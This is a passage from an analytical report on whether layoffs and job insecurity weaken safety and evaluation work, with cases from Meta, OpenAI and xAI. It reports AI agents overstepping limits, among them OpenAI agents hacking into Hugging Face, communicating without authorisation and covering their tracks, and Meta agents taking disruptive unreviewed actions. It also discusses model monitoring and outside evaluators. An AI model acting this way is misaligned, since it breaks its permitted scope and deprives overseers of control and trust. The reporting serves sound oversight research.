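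The study is limited to one company, which was also struggling with poor profits and a changing market. Response rates to the surveys ranged from 29% to 46%, and the most creative employees may simply have left. The study did not measure errors or accidents. Still, an AI evaluator who is worried about her job may run every standard test but never propose a new one that could delay a release.

### Departures and defects

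Audris Mockus used customer-reported faults to check whether faults became more common when engineers left a large software project at Avaya, which makes telephone systems. The company was outsourcing work and laying people off at the time. Faults were more common in parts of the software that people had recently left, according to Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*. New arrivals didn't seem to increase faults, perhaps because they get simple tasks. Mockus's measures of organisational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, though the code's complexity mattered more.

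Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) got the opposite result in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, which applied a similar model to Google's Chrome browser, whose team was growing fast. After controlling for how many developers shared each part of the code, they found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer faults. But they found more faults where developers had less expertise.

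The two studies may disagree because a growing team usually has somebody who can take over from a person who leaves, whereas after a layoff the nearest colleague may have gone as well. Method could also explain some of the disagreement, since the Chrome researchers analysed whole directories and Mockus analysed single files. Neither study separates people who were laid off from people who left for a better job. Together they give more support to the idea that lost expertise causes faults than to the idea that layoffs do.

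Layoffs may also leave the remaining engineers with less time. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of earlier research, found nine papers in which time pressure reduced quality and three in which it improved quality. The reviewers suspect that people under pressure do worse work because they spend less time on it.

Data breaches would be a useful outcome to study because they harm customers and many are hard to conceal. IT Brew's *Binghamton team looks for correlation between layoffs and data loss* (2024) reports that researchers led from Binghamton University began looking for a link between layoffs and breaches in 2024, and that they noted earlier research had not examined the question closely.

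### A labour dispute and a recall

The best evidence that conflict over jobs can make a product dangerous comes from a tyre factory. In August 2000, Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres because the tread on some could suddenly come off. *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002) linked many of the failures to a plant in Decatur, Illinois. Early in 1994, Firestone had demanded longer, rotating shifts there and a 30% pay cut for new employees. The workers went on strike that July, and the company hired replacements.

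Tyres made at Decatur during the dispute failed more often than tyres made there before or after, and more often than tyres from other plants. Firestone's own engineering tests, which held speed, load and temperature constant, gave similar results, so different driving conditions don't explain the failures. Krueger and Mas estimated that the extra defective tyres caused more than 40 deaths, according to Princeton University.

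Defects were unusually common in early 1994, when the regular workforce was still making the tyres and had just learned that the company wanted concessions on pay and hours. They were common again in late 1995 and early 1996, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side. Badly trained replacements can't explain the first peak. A threat to pay and hours is a form of qualitative job insecurity, so the first peak fits the theory that insecure people work less carefully.

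Yet this was a bitter strike, not a layoff, and few engineering teams contain people who regard each other as traitors. Krueger and Mas also warn against generalising, because they could study the plant only after its tyres had failed. The case does show that experienced workers can make a more dangerous product while the employer's demands are still under negotiation.

### What happened at Meta

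Meta's layoffs are the most fully reported at any AI developer. Reuters reporters reviewed scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and interviewed more than 20 people with knowledge of the company. The main events of 2026 came in this order:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior staff plan for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to take over much of employees' daily work |
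| March | Reuters reports that layoffs may affect 20% or more of staff; infrastructure teams warn of reliability problems |
| April | Reuters reports that a 10% cut is due on May 20; an internal post warns about unchecked AI agents; a flaw in account recovery exposes Instagram users from April 17; many engineers start moving to other work late in the month |
| May | Zuckerberg calls off planning for a second round of cuts on May 19; Meta lays off about 8,000 people the next day |
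| June | Hackers exploit an AI customer support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts |

Meta called the March report "speculative", according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The layoffs came about two months after that report, and Amabile and Conti's results suggest that this kind of waiting does more damage than the layoffs themselves.

Meta also moved about 7,000 employees into AI roles as part of a restructuring, nearly as many as it laid off. Some engineers ended up writing software problems to train AI models. Transfers and layoffs had shrunk some engineering units by as much as 30% by the end of May, TechSpot reports.

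Reuters also obtained internal figures, which The Next Web summarises in *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work*. The share of staff with a favourable view of the company fell from 74% to 55%. Major technical and security incidents, including service disruptions and possible data leaks, rose 40% on the previous year, and the time employees spent dealing with them rose 70%.

Meta declined to comment on the incident figures but confirmed the restructuring plan, which it described as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priority work such as producing training data. Some scenarios would have shrunk certain teams by up to 60%, but Meta said it never intended to cut the whole company by that much and that the scenarios always included moving people to other jobs.

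### Whether the layoffs caused the incidents

At first glance, Meta seems to be a clear case of job insecurity eroding safety practice. Staff were frightened and angry, thousands of people left their teams, and serious incidents became more common. A shortage of money is easy to rule out as the cause, because Meta wasn't short of it like Cohn and Wardlaw's indebted companies. Its net income in the first three months of 2026 was more than $26 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

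The bigger difficulty is that the trouble started before the May layoffs. Infrastructure teams were already warning of reliability problems in March. Suppose, for illustration, that the 40% rise compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, and that major incidents rose from 100 to 140. At the old rate, Meta would have had about 23 incidents in the six weeks after May 20. If the layoffs caused all 40 extra incidents, those weeks would have had about 63, almost three times as many as usual. That is hard to believe, because the warnings in March suggest that some of the increase came before the layoffs.

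The warnings blamed the problems on the surge in AI-generated code rather than layoffs. The April post said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen by 220% in a year, while new or improved features for users had risen by only 36%.

These numbers give a rough idea of how much the layoffs could have added to the work of checking code. If every change needs the same amount of review and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer's load is 3.2 times what it was. If a layoff then removes a tenth of the reviewers, the load becomes

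$$\frac{3.2}{0.9} \approx 3.6$$

times the original. The flood of code adds 220% to each person's work, and the layoff adds another 11% on top of that. Even in a unit that lost 30% of its people, the loss would multiply the load by about 1.4, much less than the increase in code did. The assumption about review is crude, since many AI-generated changes may be trivial, but they would have to be very trivial indeed to reverse the comparison.

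It isn't clear that Meta's engineers became less careful. Incidents rose much less than code changes, so incidents per change fell by more than half from the year before. Incidents rose about as much as new features did, and if each new feature brings a fixed risk of breaking something, the 36% rise in features would by itself produce most of a 40% rise in incidents. But many of the incidents may have had nothing to do with new features.

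The case for blaming lost staff is stronger for the time taken to fix incidents. Time spent on incidents rose faster than their number, so each one took about 21% more work on average ($1.70 / 1.40 \approx 1.21$). That is what one would expect if the person who understood a system had moved to another team. Meta may be especially vulnerable to this. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) quotes his own 2022 description of a company with strikingly little automated testing or documentation, where even code comments were rare. When nobody has written down how a system works, most of the knowledge leaves with the engineer. But code written by an AI agent could be just as slow to repair, because no engineer ever understood it.

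Fear of layoffs is harder to rule out as a cause than lost staff, since it could have begun with the first report in March. Frequent layoffs since early 2025 had already given Meta's employees reason to worry. Those earlier cuts may also have contributed to the 2026 incidents, and the dates of the internal warnings don't rule this out.

The fall in staff sentiment doesn't reflect fear of layoffs alone, however. Employees were also angry about software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents, and more than 1,600 of them signed a petition against it. Meta paused the programme in June after private conversations and performance data became visible to all staff, though it said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Despite the anxiety, engineers posted warnings about reliability in March and April, and some employees confronted the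 chief technology officer directly. This is mildly encouraging, but there is no way to know how many warnings people decided not to post.

### The Instagram breach

In June, hackers used Meta's AI customer support bot to get into prominent Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's dormant account. The flaw in account recovery had exposed users since April 17, more than a month before Meta laid off 8,000 people, so the layoffs can't have created it.

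The cuts could still have helped the flaw go unnoticed. It was open while engineers were changing teams and waiting to hear who would lose their jobs, and someone who would normally have spotted odd account recoveries may have been busy with something else. It is equally possible that the bot would have shipped with the same flaw in a year without layoffs, since companies that aren't cutting staff also release new products with security holes.

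### Data that could separate the causes

Meta itself could probably settle much of this, because it knows which teams lost people, which relied on AI agents and which had incidents. The three main explanations predict different patterns:

| Type of team | If lost staff caused the rise | If AI-generated code caused it | If it took both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost many people, used little AI-generated code | More incidents | No change | No change |
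| Kept its people, used a lot of AI-generated code | No change | More incidents | No change |
| Lost many people, used a lot of AI-generated code | More incidents | More incidents | More incidents |

Teams in the last row can't help tell the explanations apart, and they may make up much of the company. Meta wanted agents to replace people, so it had reason to shrink the teams where agents seemed to be doing the most work. An analyst would need enough teams of the other two types, with monthly incident counts and some measure of how much new code each team released.

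Comparing teams would not detect the effect of fear, because fear can spread to people whose jobs are safe. The timing of incidents would be more useful. If incidents jumped right after the March report in teams that had lost nobody and had not changed how they used AI, that would be good evidence that fear was responsible. Meta also excluded several major units from its planning for deep cuts. Employees in those units would make a reasonable comparison group if they knew they were safe, but it seems unlikely that anybody told them.

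The most direct evidence would come from the reviews engineers write after serious incidents. Each review would need to show whether a person or an AI agent made the faulty change, who approved it, and whether the engineer who previously maintained that system was still on the team. Twenty such reviews could be more informative than the company-wide total.

After the May cuts, Zuckerberg told staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year", which is close to the moratorium that Amabile and Conti recommended. If people become careless because they expect a layoff, incidents should have declined over the summer even though the missing staff did not come back. But the wording leaves room for cuts in individual teams and for layoffs in 2027, so it may not have reassured employees much. Meta also let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams, which would reduce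 incidents under either explanation.

### Cuts among AI researchers and risk reviewers

Most of the reported incidents concern the security and reliability of Meta's products. They don't show that anyone skipped an evaluation of an AI model or missed a dangerous ability in one. The support bot incident comes closest, because someone should have tested whether an outsider could use the bot to take over an account. But the failure was in what the product allowed the bot to do, and testing the underlying model for weapons knowledge or hacking skill would not have caught it.

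Cuts in 2025 were closer to the people who develop and check AI. That October, Meta laid off about 600 people from its AI unit, according to news reports at the time. Meta also lost expertise without a layoff when it reorganised its AI research. Yann LeCun, who had led that research since 2013, left at the end of the year after he began reporting to the much younger head of a new laboratory. Neither loss is much evidence about safety, since most of these people built models rather than testing them for danger.

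Meta also told some of its risk reviewers in October 2025 that automation would replace them. These employees examined new products for privacy and regulatory problems before release, so they were a second check on the engineers, much as NASA's inspectors were on its contractors. Automation has advantages for routine questions, because a program applies the same rules to every product and managers can't use job insecurity to pressure it into approving one. It is less suited to problems its rules don't cover, and Meta has said that people would continue to review novel and complex cases.

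The remaining issue is deciding which cases count as novel. If the program sorts products by engineers' answers on a form, an engineer who has overlooked a danger will leave it off the form, and the program will miss it too and pass the product as routine.

Meta replaced reviewers about six months before the Instagram flaw arose, so that change, unlike the May layoffs, could have let the flaw through. No public evidence shows that it did. An investigator would have to establish whether a person or a program reviewed the support bot's power over account recovery, and whether the old reviewers would have asked what happens when someone other than the account's owner requests help.

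## Reorganised safety teams and dismissed researchers at AI developers

Meta's risk reviewers lost work to automation while the company was cutting costs. At OpenAI, the disruption to staff who deal with catastrophic risks has mostly come from managers moving them to other teams or dismissing particular people, and from several leaders resigning. Layoffs did play a part at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but the published total doesn't separate them from other departures.

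One dismissal can frighten a whole department even if very little expertise is lost. A resignation takes expertise away but doesn't necessarily frighten anyone.

| When | What happened | Type of event |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | OpenAI dismisses Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher | Dismissal |
| May 2024 | The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resign, and the company dissolves the team | Resignations, then restructuring |
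| Early 2026 | OpenAI dismisses an executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT | Dismissal |
| February 2026 | OpenAI moves the six or seven members of its Mission Alignment team to other divisions | Restructuring |
| From February 2026 | More than 50 researchers and engineers leave xAI | Layoffs, dismissals and resignations |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly disbands its Preparedness team, which it denies | Restructuring |
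| Around October 1, 2026 | OpenAI dismisses three members of its safety staff | Dismissals |

### Teams that OpenAI broke up

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. Fortune (2024) reported in May that both were leaving, and OpenAI dissolved the team soon afterwards. The company had promised it 20% of its computing power, but Leike wrote after resigning that the team had struggled to get enough. If so, the team was losing the capacity to do its work while its members were still employed.

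The Mission Alignment team was much smaller, and much of its job was explaining the company's goals to the public and other employees. OpenAI called the team's break-up routine restructuring and said its members would do similar work elsewhere (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*). The team's leader became "chief futurist". The break-up is weak evidence that OpenAI tests its models less.

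It does fit a wider policy of spreading safety work across research and product departments. A safety specialist who works alongside the people building a product may hear about a problem sooner. But she may also report to a manager responsible for the release date. NASA's safety offices similarly depended on the programmes they were supposed to oversee.

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. The newspaper reported in August 2026 that the company had done so at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as part of streamlining before an initial public offering. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical threats, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness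 team* (2026) apologised for its own version of the story and reported that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated an article about it on August 18.

In both accounts, senior people in separate areas handle separate dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team, which matters when a danger spans more than one area. OpenAI's agents hacked into companies that summer. They also communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A specialist in cyberattacks might judge the agents' hacking skill acceptable and assume that someone else was worrying about the concealment. Constantin's article argues that no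 single team now considers all the dangers together. Jain could still do so, provided the specialists bring their doubts to her and she has time to compare them.

The team's leadership has been unstable. OpenAI moved an earlier head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Counting Scandinaro, the team has had three heads in about two years. By comparison, the US Navy keeps the director of its nuclear programme for at least eight years. Johannes Heidecke, who preceded Jain as head of safety, and Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's ethics lead, also left in 2026.

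### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. In a June 2024 interview, he said he had sent three outside researchers a document about future safety measures after checking it for anything sensitive. He had also complained to the board about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz cautions in *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter issue from the same month, that the details come from Aschenbrenner alone.

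In a second case, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed a vice president who worked on product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, partly because she doubted the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex, which she denied. The company also said her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised at work.

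Both people had raised concerns before they lost their jobs, but this is weak evidence of retaliation. Raising concerns is part of safety and policy work, so almost anyone dismissed from those teams will have raised some, even at a company that never retaliates. Showing retaliation would require evidence that critics lost their jobs more often than colleagues who had done the same things but kept quiet.

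### The October 2026 dismissals

The best-documented case involves Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal records for that investigation, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI dismissed the three about a month later. On October 8 they published a four-page letter to the company's safety leadership, and each gave an account on X. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR describe what they said:

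| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason the person says OpenAI gave | The person's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for the outside investigators | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | Worked on the investigation and on keeping AI models open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
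| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked |

Korbak added that he was told the reason for his dismissal only verbally, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni called the reasons a pretext and said he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. In their letter, the three also denied telling the press about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, the subject of an article on September 1.

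OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it established this in a "thorough investigation", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that contact with evaluators was at least part of the case against at least one of them, which is consistent with what Korbak and Balesni say. OpenAI has not publicly described any particular violation.

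Two of the three dismissed researchers were involved in an investigation that embarrassed OpenAI. That looks suspicious, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was punishing cooperation with METR or enforcing its rules evenly. People who handle sensitive records and deal with outsiders every week also have the most opportunities to break a rule about those records, so these two could have been the most likely to be dismissed in either case.

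Company records could probably settle much of this. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a dated entry. There should also be instructions on what Korbak could tell METR, and if there are none, it is harder to accept that he broke a clear policy. The most useful comparison would be with employees who shared similar material, or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed, and still have their jobs. At the Millstone nuclear station, the company had destroyed the records needed for such a comparison.

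### Whether colleagues became afraid

In their letter, the three wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and that current employees were "afraid to speak". Wang thought the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

They may well know how some former colleagues feel. However, frightened colleagues are more likely to contact them than those who think they deserved to be dismissed, so what they hear probably overstates how frightened employees are in general. In an internal memo responding to the letter, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with its recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." This describes the company's intentions, but whether employees speak up depends on what they believe, which the memo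 doesn't show.

OpenAI's reluctance to give details may have made the fear worse. If the company had said, for example, that Korbak sent METR a particular file without permission, his colleagues could have avoided sending such files and kept talking to METR about everything else. Since they don't know what he did, the cautious choice is to talk to METR less about everything. OpenAI may have kept quiet to protect the privacy of the three, or in case they sued.

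Complaints about a chill also predate October 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the dangers of very advanced AI. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over what was appropriate to publish. This differs from fear of dismissal, since a researcher with a secure job can still be refused permission to publish. But if Kokotajlo was right, some OpenAI staff were already holding back two years before the dismissals.

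### Outside evaluators after the dismissals

The three worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access, a prediction that outsiders can check.

OpenAI continued the work. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff would assess the company from the inside. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a second planned METR assessment would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

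The worry about access was better founded. On September 12, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages.

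The rules on conversations matter most for employees with something to report. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Under Apollo's publication terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

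An evaluator outside the approved group cannot tell Apollo that a test is broken without her employer knowing she made contact. Pilots who use NASA's confidential reporting system run much less risk. Apollo's arrangement may protect OpenAI's secrets well, but it offers little to anyone who is afraid of their employer finding out.

OpenAI points out that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and says it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The pilot has other strengths. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the organisation's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted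 findings.

METR and Redwood Research described their summer investigation as brief, so OpenAI is probably under more outside scrutiny now than it was then, though much less than Altman promised. Korbak sees the programme as a quiet retreat from that promise. Even if he is right, the dismissals may not have caused the retreat. Altman made the promise less than three weeks before the dismissals, and OpenAI's lawyers or security staff might have narrowed it anyway. No public count exists of how many employees spoke to outside evaluators before or after October.

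### Departures from xAI

More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on xAI's Grok models left after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to The Information. The total includes layoffs, dismissals and voluntary departures. Meta and Thinking Machines, another AI company, were hiring xAI staff at the time, so some of them probably left for better offers. Every xAI founder except Musk has also left.

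The departure most relevant to safety was an early one. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a founder who led both research and safety at xAI, announced in February that he was leaving. He thanked Musk and said he would remain a friend of the team, which does not suggest a dispute. But the colleagues who took over his safety work still lost the person who had been leading it.

Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the others worked on safety, or whether anyone replaced them. The departures of 2026 can't have caused xAI's best-known failures, which happened earlier. Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, and late that year X, Musk's social network, filled with sexual images that the chatbot had made of people without their consent. These failures may have persuaded some people to leave.

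### The July 2026 letter

AI staff have spoken out. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to NPR, the dismissed researchers credit Wang in their own letter with coining "pacing" in this sense.

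Two years earlier, only 13 people had signed a letter about the right to voice concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. The 2024 signatories were criticising their own employers' use of confidentiality agreements, while the 2026 letter was addressed to a government, so the difference in numbers doesn't necessarily mean that AI staff have become braver. By September, some executives at the top AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, so the 2026 signatories may have held views close to those of their bosses.

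Signing alongside many others also protects each person. If an employer punished five out of 500 signers, each would face a 1% risk. An evaluator who writes a memo about a flawed test doesn't have that protection. The letter therefore shows that many AI employees will take a position on policy, but not that they would tell a manager that next week's release isn't ready.

Still, the letter is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that job insecurity makes AI employees too afraid to express any disagreement. More than 1,100 of them signed it two months after Meta laid off a tenth of its staff, while other technology companies were also cutting jobs. Because the letter came before the October dismissals, it can't show whether they changed anything.

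### How to find out whether staff speak up

These events show who left and which teams changed, but not whether evaluators now run fewer tests or keep more doubts to themselves. OpenAI could have dismissed three people in October without losing any reports if everyone else carried on as before, and evaluators could have stopped mentioning awkward results even if nobody had been dismissed.

A survey could ask staff directly whether they had reported the last serious problem they noticed. The difficulty is that frightened people may not answer. Imagine a safety department of 100 people, 40 of whom are afraid to raise concerns. If 20% of the frightened ones respond and 50% of the others do, the survey gets 8 frightened respondents out of 38. It would put the share who are afraid at

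$$\frac{8}{8 + 30} \approx 21\%,$$

about half the true figure. The response rate of 38% would look respectable next to the 22% and 11.7% in the surveys of American pipefitters and South Korean semiconductor workers. Any survey of AI staff therefore needs to report how many people it invited, and preferably which teams the answers came from.

Records from internal reporting channels avoid that problem, and California's SB 53 already requires large developers to run an anonymous channel. A drop in the number of reports after October 1 would be ambiguous, but the subjects of the reports would be more informative. If employees kept reporting minor faults but stopped questioning senior managers' decisions, fear would be the more likely explanation.

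The embedded assessors could provide the best measure, using the same idea as the comparison of Swedish injury registers. If METR found 20 problems in OpenAI's training records and employees had already written up 15 of them, the reporting rate would be 75%. If a second assessment of similar records six months later found that employees had written up only 8 of 20, the rate would have fallen to 40%. METR would then have to find out whether employees had missed the other 12 or had noticed them and said nothing.

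## Which mechanisms carry over to safety and evaluation work at AI developers

Nobody has published a count like that for an AI developer. The case that layoffs make AI models less safe therefore has to combine studies of other workers with the little that outsiders know about AI companies. It goes roughly like this:

1. Safety staff at AI developers feel that their jobs are under threat.
2. People who feel such a threat follow rules less, report less or check less.
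3. The work they neglect matters, and no other check replaces it.
4. So it becomes more likely that a company releases a dangerous model or loses control of one.

All the premises have to be true at once. Someone who gives each of the first three a 70% chance of being true at a particular company, and treats them as independent, should give all three only about a 34% chance ($0.7^3$). Lost expertise can do harm even when nobody is afraid, so that harm doesn't depend on the first premise.

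### What safety staff stand to lose

The best reason to doubt that safety staff fear for their jobs is that AI companies compete fiercely for people like them, and a researcher who could start at a rival next month has little reason to fear a layoff. According to Fortune (2025), this competition had shifted power to the most coveted employees, at least "for now".

The evidence suggests that experienced safety researchers are in demand. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could work alone and supervise others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published material on hiring in the field, reaches the same conclusion, but it relies partly on the MATS interviews and warns that many of its sources are outdated or unreliable. It also cites an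 analysis in which nearly half of the AI developers' posts on one job board required information security skills. An evaluator who tests models for hacking ability therefore probably has many job options.

Junior staff have fewer job options. The review projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), an unofficial count, found 69 advertised posts at eight safety organisations in June 2026. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles and 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers. The count leaves out the large AI developers and jobs filled through personal contacts. A junior evaluator at OpenAI also has experience that a new graduate lacks, and she could probably find ordinary engineering work, but she would face a lot of competition to stay in safety.

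How someone leaves may affect their job prospects as much as their seniority does. According to MATS Research, the strongest point in a candidate's favour is a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with them. People laid off with their whole team can still get good references, but someone the company accuses of a breach of trust may not. NPR reports that Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that people inside the company were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit them. The damage to her prospects is hard to predict, because some safety organisations may think better of a person who lost a job for raising concerns.

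A new job also may not replace what the old one paid. OpenAI's pay in shares averaged $1.5 million per employee, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). A few very large grants can pull up that average, so a typical evaluator may get much less. Employees usually receive the shares gradually, a process called *vesting*, and lose whatever hasn't vested when they leave. At most technology companies, nothing vests for a year, and then the first 25% does (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

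OpenAI shortened the wait before new employees receive their first shares to six months in April 2025 and abolished it in December. xAI made a similar change, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). HR Grapevine (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. This suggests that OpenAI's managers thought the fear of losing shares could change how people work. However, they were probably thinking of ambitious projects rather than safety work, and they also wanted to attract recruits.

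Ending the one-year wait removes only part of the loss. Suppose an employee has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, and she loses her job after 11 months. She keeps 11/48 of the grant, or about $920,000, instead of nothing, but she still loses nearly $3.1 million. The loss is larger if the company's value has risen since she joined, because a new employer will offer her a grant at today's prices.

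Even vested shares can be hard to sell. Anthropic's shares still had no public market when the company applied to list on the stock market in October 2026, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). Employees who expect to become rich when their company lists have a reason to avoid trouble until then.

Foreign staff may have less time to look for work. People on an H-1B, a common visa for engineers in the United States, normally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. That might be easy for a senior researcher but not for a junior one who needs several rounds of interviews.

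Losing a job at an AI developer can also mean losing access to the models. MATS Research distinguishes safety research from the work of building safeguards into live products, which people can't study outside the leading developers. Those companies prefer to fill the product jobs from their own engineering staff, so a specialist who leaves one developer may struggle to get the same job at another. Someone who took the job to make AI less dangerous might mind this more than losing the shares. She might even keep quiet about a flawed test because she wants to influence later releases, a reason for silence that few poultry plant workers have.

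Most senior safety staff have little reason to fear unemployment, but many could lose a great deal by leaving their current employer. It is unclear whether they feel threatened, because nobody has published a survey of job insecurity among them. Their good prospects elsewhere also make a company more likely to lose expertise after layoffs, since the people who can leave most easily are often the hardest to replace.

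### An evaluator with a late result

An example with invented numbers shows how much these differences could matter. Two days before a launch, an evaluator finds that the model will help with a cyberattack if the user splits the request into innocent-looking steps. Reporting this would probably delay the launch by two weeks. The evaluator could be Ana, who joined recently and has offers from two rival companies, or Ben, who has worked there for two years while the company's value has multiplied. Each thinks reporting the problem would raise their chance of losing the job within a year by five percentage points.

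| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost while looking for work | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Unvested shares lost | $500,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Shares from a new employer | −$450,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Total loss if the job ends | $80,000 | $3,150,000 |
| Expected cost of reporting (5% of the total) | $4,000 | $157,500 |

Reporting costs Ben almost 40 times as much as it costs Ana. Even if a vindictive manager raised her added risk to 25 percentage points, her expected cost would be only $20,000.

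This treats silence as safe, which it may not be. If criminals exploit the flaw after the launch, the company may search the test logs and discover that Ben saw it. The $\Delta p$ in the expected cost of speaking up is therefore the added risk of losing the job after reporting ($r$) minus the added risk after staying silent ($q$). With $L$ still the loss if the job ends,

$$\text{expected cost of speaking up} = (r - q) \times L.$$

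Ben's cost falls to $94,500 if $q$ is 2% and to −$94,500 if $q$ is 8%, so at 8% reporting protects him. He then has a much stronger selfish reason to report than Ana does, because he has more to lose. Large unvested shareholdings make people cautious, but whether caution leads them to speak up depends on the company. Staying silent is the cautious choice if managers remember who delayed a launch and never ask who missed a flaw.

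Ben might also worry about the value of his shares. If an unreported flaw had a 10% chance of causing a scandal that cut the share price by a tenth, staying silent would cost him an expected $40,000 on his unvested shares alone. A two-week delay could also lower the price, though probably by less than a scandal would.

The sums don't show who would be more frightened. Ben may already have sold enough shares to live on for years, while Ana may have debts and a family to support. In the survey of American and Italian workers, trouble paying bills predicted unreported accidents, but job insecurity did not. The sums also leave out the people the cyberattack would hurt, who may matter more to a conscientious evaluator than the money.

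### When the harm falls on other people

Most of the research on job insecurity and safety covers workers who could get hurt themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful even when they are afraid for their jobs. An evaluator lacks that reason, so fear of losing her job might affect her more. But people may take risks with their own bodies that they would not impose on others, and many safety researchers chose the work to prevent harm.

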